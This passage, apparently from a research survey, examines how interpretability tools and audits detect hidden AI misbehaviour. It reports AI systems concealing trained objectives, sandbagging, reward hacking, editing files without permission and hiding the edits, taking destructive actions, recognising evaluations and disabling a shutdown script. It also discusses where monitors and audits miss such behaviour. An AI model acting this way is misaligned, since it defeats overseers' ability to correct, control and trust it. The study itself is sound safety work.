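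A graph can also be complete and still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by ablating features in the original model on 20 prompts. The graphs' predicted influence between two features had a fairly good rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. But when they made the same change in the original model and in the frozen, error-corrected replacement model, the effects matched reasonably well one layer later and less well in the layers after that. The match was slightly worse for larger dictionaries, even though those dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations better.

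The cross-layer design may be partly responsible. Suppose a model computes B from A, and then C from B. A feature at A's layer can write the outputs for both B and C, so the graph shows A causing C directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose logic is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour. An auditor who wanted to interrupt the computation at B couldn't tell from such a graph that B was involved.

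### What dictionaries miss

As researchers hoped, larger dictionaries leave out somewhat less. In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* described the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million features. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. That year, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced one layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had when 10% of its training computation was complete.

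In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes, starting at 300,000 features, to cover every MLP block at once. On the 18-layer model, the largest dictionary had ten million features, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and 88 active features per token. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the dictionary of 30 million features had a higher error, 21.7%, even with more than twice as many active features per token. Larger dictionaries reduced the error on both models. On the 18-layer model, they also improved the completeness and replacement scores, with diminishing returns.

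The missing part probably includes rare concepts, because a dictionary of limited size reduces its error most by learning common ones. It could easily miss a trigger phrase that almost never appears in ordinary text. An auditor who checked every feature for signs of danger would then find nothing, because the mechanism would be in the error nodes.

Enlarging the dictionary also makes its features more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features from larger dictionaries tended to cover fewer. So a bigger dictionary gives the auditor more features to check and makes each one less informative. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 250 years of full-time work to label 30 million. Language models can write labels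 much faster, though in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable.

The computation is manageable by comparison. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. Training one with five million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

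Researchers outside the large companies now have dictionaries for fairly large open models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used sparse autoencoders with up to 262,000 features per layer on Gemma 3 27B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) built attribution graphs from transcoders for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Open cross-layer transcoders are available for smaller models such as Llama 3.2 1B, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

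*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that ordinary MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. If so, an auditor could trace neurons directly and avoid reconstruction error and its error nodes altogether. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, who found transcoder features better than neurons on every measure. However, they selected neurons only by how active they were, which may explain why the neurons did worse.

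### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph depends on which features the prompt activates and where the heads attend. Changing a few words of the prompt may change both. A model with GPT-2's vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can make a graph for each.

Making a large sample of graphs is feasible. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that one graph takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. At 90 seconds each, a hundred machines could produce a million graphs in about ten days. Reading them is much harder. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a program that groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. On two circuits about capital cities, the simplified graphs had an average completeness of 0.83 and an average replacement score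 of 0.53. Tests with different places suggested that only part of each circuit carried over from one prompt to another.

Reading the connections from the weights would be better. The product dₛ · eₜ, called a virtual weight, is the same on every prompt. But virtual weights are full of interference. Because the features' directions overlap, almost every pair has some connection, even if the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the virtual weights of the 18-layer model over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million, a significant proportion joined features that were never active at the same time.

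They tried to filter out the interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features were active together. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But the filter hides inhibition, because a feature that always switches off another will never be active alongside it. An auditor looking for whatever turns off a model's refusals could therefore miss it.

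The approach worked well on a narrow task. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these features were easy to interpret. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. The researchers could plot what each feature did on every sum. From the plots, they learned that they had mislabelled several features when they had only examples of ordinary text. They point out that mistakes must be more common with a vaguer subject such as refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

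The results are discouraging for a whole model, even a tiny one. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between the tokens, positions, features and outputs of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. One of the largest pushed the model toward predicting "utions" after the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE". "Utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight could only do harm, but other paths outweighed it.

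Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with those that affected the output least. Removing 70% hardly changed the model's predictions, and removing 85% made them slightly worse. Removing 99%, which left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, badly damaged performance. From a sample, they estimated that nearly half of all the virtual weights help the model, at least a little. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would still require about eight million virtual weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model, though each might be easier to understand than a parameter. Turner and colleagues think a different choice of features could give a sparser description, but doubt that a better way to filter the weights would.

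### Training models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the problem by training transformers whose weights are almost all zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, and there are no interference weights to filter out, as *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out.

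The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task, replacing everything else with its average activation. A node in a circuit could be a single neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge was a single nonzero weight. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well.

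One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects opening quotation marks and another records which kind they are. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. These neurons and channels have only 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit, so a person could check all of them for other uses.

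Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close too few brackets after a very long list, because the length would dilute the average. The model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is useful to an auditor because understanding the mechanism revealed a failure on inputs that nobody had tested.

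Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple. Even so, the channels in their account of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts of the circuit they left out had another 1,217.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match frontier models. They also couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in November 2026. Encouragingly, making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability.

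Later work has gone further in some ways. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked mathematical proofs. With 90% of the weights set to zero, about 42 million remain. These models are much less sparse than ones that keep one weight in a thousand, and the task is narrow. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one, which isn't true of dense models.

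Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small bridges at every layer that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and converted the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. Matching a whole frontier model this way would take far too much compute. An auditor might be able to match it on a narrow set of prompts, such as ones that test for deception, but they have only proposed this.

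### Small circuits that mislead

A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent how a model works. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the OpenAI experiments in early 2026 and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. He then tested a nonsense task in which the model had to output "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned such a rule. The ordinary version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. For the nonsense task, the search had evidently combined existing nodes into a new mechanism rather than finding one the model had learned.

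Another test used a simplified version of the indirect object task, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for the search, so a circuit could get the right answer by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on these examples. On pairs of names with the same gender, many of these circuits were almost always wrong. The full model was right on 81% of those pairs, so it couldn't have been relying on the second name.

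Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. He also set removed parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. His results still weaken the main evidence for weight-sparse models, which is that their circuits are small. He suggests repeating the comparison with a search that also requires circuits to pass a good test of faithfulness.

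Korznikov and colleagues' model limits how many neurons are active, which takes less compute than making the weights sparse. A language model described a sample of the model's neurons, then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would be active on new text. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Allowing eight active neurons instead of 64 made the sparse model worse at predicting text, but making its MLP blocks about 2.3 times wider compensated. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced the model's prediction almost fully. These results come from a five-layer model trained on children's stories, and the method does not simplify attention.

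### Splitting weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for sparsity in the weights of an ordinary model, without retraining it. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. A second network learns to estimate which pieces the model needs for each token. Training makes this set as small as possible, provided the other pieces can be removed without changing the output.

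Bushnaq and colleagues count pieces as unnecessary only if any combination of them can be removed, wholly or in part, without changing the output. Otherwise, two pieces that cancel each other could seem unnecessary in a simple test, because removing both changes nothing, even though removing just one would change the output. The researchers can't test every combination, so at each step they try some at random and search for others that change the output as much as possible. This would give an auditor some protection against the cancelling effects and hidden backups that defeat ordinary ablation.

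Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. The decomposition covered every weight matrix except those that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to token scores. It used about 10,000 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many of the attention pieces spanned several heads. The researchers understood some of the pieces well enough to edit the model's weights by hand and change its predictions about emotions.

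The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in place. Lower loss is better. The last column gives the share of the original training computation the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
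| Every piece with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above one half | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model well, but the small set an auditor would read reproduces it much less accurately. The 8% to 12% range is close to the 10% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. OpenAI replaced only one layer, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues simplified nearly their whole model, but that model is far smaller than GPT-4.

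In the strict test, Bushnaq and colleagues let a search choose which supposedly unneeded pieces to remove, and measured how far the model's predictions moved, on a scale where 0 means no change. After 20 steps the score was 0.83, and the model still wrote text that made some sense. After 160 steps it was 25, whereas giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. They argue that a decomposition needn't survive every possible attack to be faithful, but they haven't settled how much it should survive. Until they do, an auditor can't assume that the thousands of pieces marked as unneeded on a prompt have no effect on the answer.

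## What audits of production models have examined

Unlike a researcher studying the IOI circuit, who knows from the start which behaviour to explain, a safety auditor has to find out whether a model has a dangerous behaviour. Researchers practise this with auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another tries to discover it without hints.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an auditing game in which the model had been trained to conceal a reward-hacking objective. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective anyway. In another 2025 game, the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Auditors couldn't identify the sandbagging models with only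 black-box access, which let them send prompts and read the replies but not look inside the model.

So auditors can find an objective that a model has learned to hide, but four attempts are very little evidence of how often they would succeed. Even if all four teams had worked under identical conditions, three successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't play again because they now know the answer. Later in 2025, a team that included some of the game's organisers replaced the human auditors of this model with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

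### Automated investigators

Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to run a much larger test. They trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

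How a model learns a behaviour might affect how hard the behaviour is to find, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to show each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and two from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which showed them only examples of evasive answers, or KTO, which also penalised confessions. The KTO models confessed less.

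The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each run it questioned one model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 in total.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
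|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One way of getting unusual text from the model, used by the investigator alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the target's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
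| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They work by taking the model out of its role as an assistant, in which it has learned to be evasive. When the model that favours Anthropic staff had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained with SFT. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped find it.

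Two of the five white-box tools were forms of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations and so changes its replies. The other three read activations: a sparse autoencoder; the logit lens, which turns activations from the middle of the model directly into predicted words; and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in plain English. Each of these three was used on 50 general prompts at a single layer, either layer 40 or layer 50. None of the five tools traced a connection between components.

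Among models that had gone through SFT, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. They lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models trained with KTO. Averaged over all four kinds of training, the change was less than half a point. Steering towards honesty accounts for much of this poor result. The other four tools alone would have raised the average by about three points.

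*AuditBench* found white-box tools least useful on models that won't disclose their behavior, which is discouraging because those are the models for which auditors most need such tools. A smaller experiment in *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows how much black-box auditing depends on disclosure. An auditing agent had to identify biases planted in a set of models, and its success with black-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily each model described its bias.

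### Clues that the investigator missed

Examining a model's internals did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific legislation. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs using chat alone. The sparse autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so finding the problem did not require access to the model's internals.

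In another case, the investigator had relevant evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. A model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are closely related to this behavior. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for cheating.

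Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator ignored its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. At other times a tool misled it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. With Petri's transcripts, it found the model that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it also stopped exploring for itself, and found the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60.

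Better investigators may close some of this gap, since much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are available. But the test was easier than a real audit in at least two ways. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces in its activations that are unusually easy to read. All 56 models also had something to find, so the results don't measure how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

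An auditor also can't use the success rates to work out how many problems remain in a production model. Suppose an audit finds three problems. If the tools catch 58% of problems, there are probably about five in total, and two are still hidden. If they catch 22%, the average across tools for the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, there are probably about 14, and 11 are still hidden. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their training methods produces models closest in auditing difficulty to future frontier models, so an auditor has no basis for choosing between these estimates.

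### What developers look for inside their models

Anthropic's recent reports on its own models rely mainly on monitoring activations and steering. A common monitoring tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads activations and predicts whether some property is present. For example, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, identifies an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that can detect it in real time. Goodfire cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

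Probes are practical because auditors can use them without understanding the rest of the network. But auditors have to decide what to look for before training a probe, and a probe for reward hacking won't detect a secret loyalty. A probe also doesn't show how the model arrived at the property it detects or what the model will do with it. Steering provides a little more information, since it tests whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour, but it doesn't show the steps in between either. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to identify those steps.

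Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview before its successor, Claude Mythos 5. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The researchers used gradients to find the features that mattered most to the model's behaviour. The learned features included ones for strategic manipulation, bypassing security, and guilt over wrongdoing.

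These features helped researchers interpret some unusual incidents. During internal testing, early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to cover it up in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. One got the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method and disguised how accurate its answer was. Another edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history. The newsletter kenhuangus quotes Anthropic's finding that features for concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning. This is valuable evidence because it makes an innocent mistake less likely. However, the researchers knew where to look because they had already seen the suspicious behaviour. Features from a single layer also don't show how the model got from a forbidden shortcut to a plan for hiding it.

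Anthropic went on to monitor activations more systematically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same weights, has a chapter of about 120 pages on alignment, of which 20 are on the model's internals. Automated monitors looked for four things that the model might not mention in its text:

- awareness that it was misbehaving
- awareness that someone was testing or grading it
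- negative reactions
- reasons for stopping a task early

The monitoring found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressions while it took them. The model also showed significant awareness of being evaluated, some of which an auditor who read only its text would have missed.

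Anthropic looked more closely at the model's awareness of graders, which increased during training, differed between groups of coding tasks, and was lower in ordinary use. Steering the model against this awareness changed how it communicated while coding. In a separate test, the researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, a way to check whether good behaviour depends on the model noticing that it is being tested.

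All of this work examines chosen properties. No heading in the card's sections on internals or on the reliability of the assessment mentions circuit tracing. The best-known circuit tracing on a production model is still the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The November 2026 card for the newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, also has a white-box section, as the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, show.

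Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an update warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The update also discusses "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. OpenAI measures this using the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reading a chain of thought is much easier than tracing a circuit, but it covers only what the model writes down, and the Mythos 5 results show that this isn't everything.

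Google's approach to misalignment was less developed in late 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls this approach "exploratory" and lists four main areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation.

### Claims about problems nobody has found

A developer that wants to release a model has to judge what its audits missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this explicitly. One of its eight claims about misalignment is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and it supports this with four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment unlikely. Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of how the models were actually trained each make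 it somewhat unlikely.

Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. If a model behaved well because it could tell when it was being assessed, the alignment assessment would be misleading. If earlier models had done the same, Anthropic's experience with them would be misleading too. The report lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more common than Anthropic believes.

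For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. It also says that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. This caution makes sense because no one can test more than a small fraction of the possible inputs.

None of the eight claims includes a coverage figure, and neither does the executive summary of the Mythos 5 card. Anthropic expresses its conclusions as verbal ratings. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in that summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. Readers can't check either rating against the share of the model's features, connections or possible inputs covered. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these cards, describes how companies like Anthropic reach such ratings: "A bunch of data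 is gathered, and then we vibe." He still tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low.

### What outside assessors can examine

Until recently, outside assessors worked mostly with the text that models write. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which companies often withhold from the public. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) checked whether it could automate AI research. METR used the model through an API, the interface that ordinary developers use, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

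In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says it should close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

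Access of this kind could make a mechanistic audit possible, but METR has so far used its deeper view of Anthropic to study how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Any published audit of internals would face the same difficulty, since a developer might well redact a detailed map of a production model's circuits for the same reason.

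OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own assignment.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, copies saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run that its own checks may have missed | Samples from saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records |
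| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Model internals, through its own interpretability platform |

These are substantial investigations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. But the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had offered, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

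Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and says that Transluce's access won't be comparable to an employee's. The terms don't mention weights or activations, though Transluce may ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refuses. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

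Goodfire is the assessor assigned to analyse internals, so its work comes closest to an outside mechanistic audit, though it is more like technical support than an independent inspection. According to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, although he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

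Goodfire has ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is one of its backers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer because it thought it could do more good as a separate company.

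## How much coverage safety assurance would need

How much of a model an audit must cover depends on what the developer wants to claim. An auditor can show that a model contains a mechanism for cheating by finding one, but to show that it contains none, the auditor has to account for everything that could be one.

Safety researchers would like to make claims such as "this model will never lie". Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning doesn't normally support such claims, because it measures average performance over a distribution of inputs. Suppose a model passes all of a million randomly chosen test prompts. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about three in a million. That still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations, and the result doesn't apply to prompts that an attacker designs.

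### Checking every feature

Elhage and colleagues suggested a way around this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Olah, a co-author, returned to it in his essay. The auditor would list every feature in the model and check each one. A model has a limited number of features, even though the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. If everything the model computes passes through its features and the list is complete, even a prompt that nobody has imagined can activate only features on the list. The auditor might also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Behavioural tests can't offer this, because somebody has to choose the prompts.

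The list would certainly contain alarming features, since a model that can follow a spy novel needs some way to represent deception. Elhage and colleagues would therefore try to show that a model's deception features never take part in certain circuits, rather than that it has no such features. Those circuits might include the ones that determine what the model tells a user. So even the original proposal requires covering some interactions as well as individual features.

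Superposition, in which features overlap, makes it hard to know when an audit has found every feature. If features never overlapped, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 4,096 of them, and an auditor could find one, subtract it from the activations, and repeat until nothing was left. When features overlap, subtracting one damages others, and there is no fixed total to count towards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic had found just over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, which would be at most about 3% of the total.

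Olah hopes that features will turn out to be organised, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Some language models seem to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. With 1,000 tokens and 50 languages there would be 50,000 such features, but an auditor who knew the pattern would need only 1,050 labels and one rule. Similar features also recur in different models, so some of the work might carry over. But a safety audit is largely a search for exceptions, and the auditor would be trusting the rule to hold for all 50,000 features.

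### What a complete list could leave out

Checking every feature can guarantee safety only if the model represents everything as features. Researchers have plenty of evidence that models represent many things as directions in their activations, but the guarantee requires every representation to be a direction, and every direction to have a meaning that people can understand on its own. Sceptics call this the strong feature hypothesis and have several reasons to doubt it.

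Some variables make sense only inside a computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that doesn't correspond to anything in its input or output. If a model has a feature like this, an auditor would learn very little about it by looking at the texts on which it is active.

A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't store anywhere as a feature. The chess program AlphaZero chooses a move partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because of that search, the reason may exist only in the search as a whole. A model that pursued a goal in a similar way might have no "goal" feature for an auditor to find.

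There may be no single correct list of a model's features. A model that recognises three colours and three shapes could use just six features, one for each colour and shape. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red square". With enough capacity, it could learn one feature for every example in its training data, producing a list that is perfectly accurate but explains nothing.

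These arguments are about what could happen, and language models may turn out to be more neatly organised than a chess engine. A defender of enumeration could also list something other than features. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves, so a computation without its own feature would still appear somewhere among the pieces. But the auditor would then have to understand what the pieces do together, losing the advantage of a feature list, whose entries could each be read separately. These problems matter little to an auditor who is only looking for examples of bad behaviour, since many worrying things do seem to have features.

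Features that are harmless individually may also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a coding agent has features for "this test will fail", "the reviewer reads only the log" and "the log can be edited". A competent agent needs all three. If together they lead it to falsify the log, an auditor who approved them one at a time has missed the danger. *Deep Deceptiveness* argues that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of an AI's thoughts. Deceiving people may be useful for the AI's goals, and an AI that is good at finding useful actions could discover this without having any specifically deceptive part. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* adds that "deception" describes a system's intentions while a circuit describes an algorithm, and that researchers need to work out how the two are related before looking for deception in circuits.

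So the auditor has to check combinations. For a model with a million features, at a million checks per second:

| Size of group | Number of groups | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 million | 1 second |
| Two | 500 billion | 6 days |
| Three | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5,300 years |
| Four | 4.2 × 10²² | 1.3 billion years |

Most of these groups never occur, because few features are active at once. The dictionary trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, which form only about 2.1 million triples, and the same computer could check them in two seconds. But the auditor would then cover only the combinations that arise on the prompts somebody tried, which is the limitation enumeration was supposed to remove.

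ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* suggests a less strict standard. Suppose researchers find a curve-detecting circuit in an image model. To prove anything about the model's output, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve" circuit elsewhere that cancels it. ARC thinks an explanation may reasonably assume that no such circuit exists until someone points one out. For the small models that pick the largest of several numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the guaranteed minimums did. The assumption seems a sensible default for circuits that arise by accident in training, but it would be a poor one for a model that had learned to hide something, because nobody would have pointed out the hidden part.

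### Partial understanding

In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites several obstacles, including self-repair and persistent reconstruction error in feature dictionaries. Models also now do much of their work through long chains of reasoning and repeated tool use, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complicated than a single pass. The team now prefers to start from a specific safety problem and try the simplest methods first.

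Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them. When researchers suppressed this recognition with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They learned that the 0% was wrong while understanding very little of the model. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown did, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its internals.

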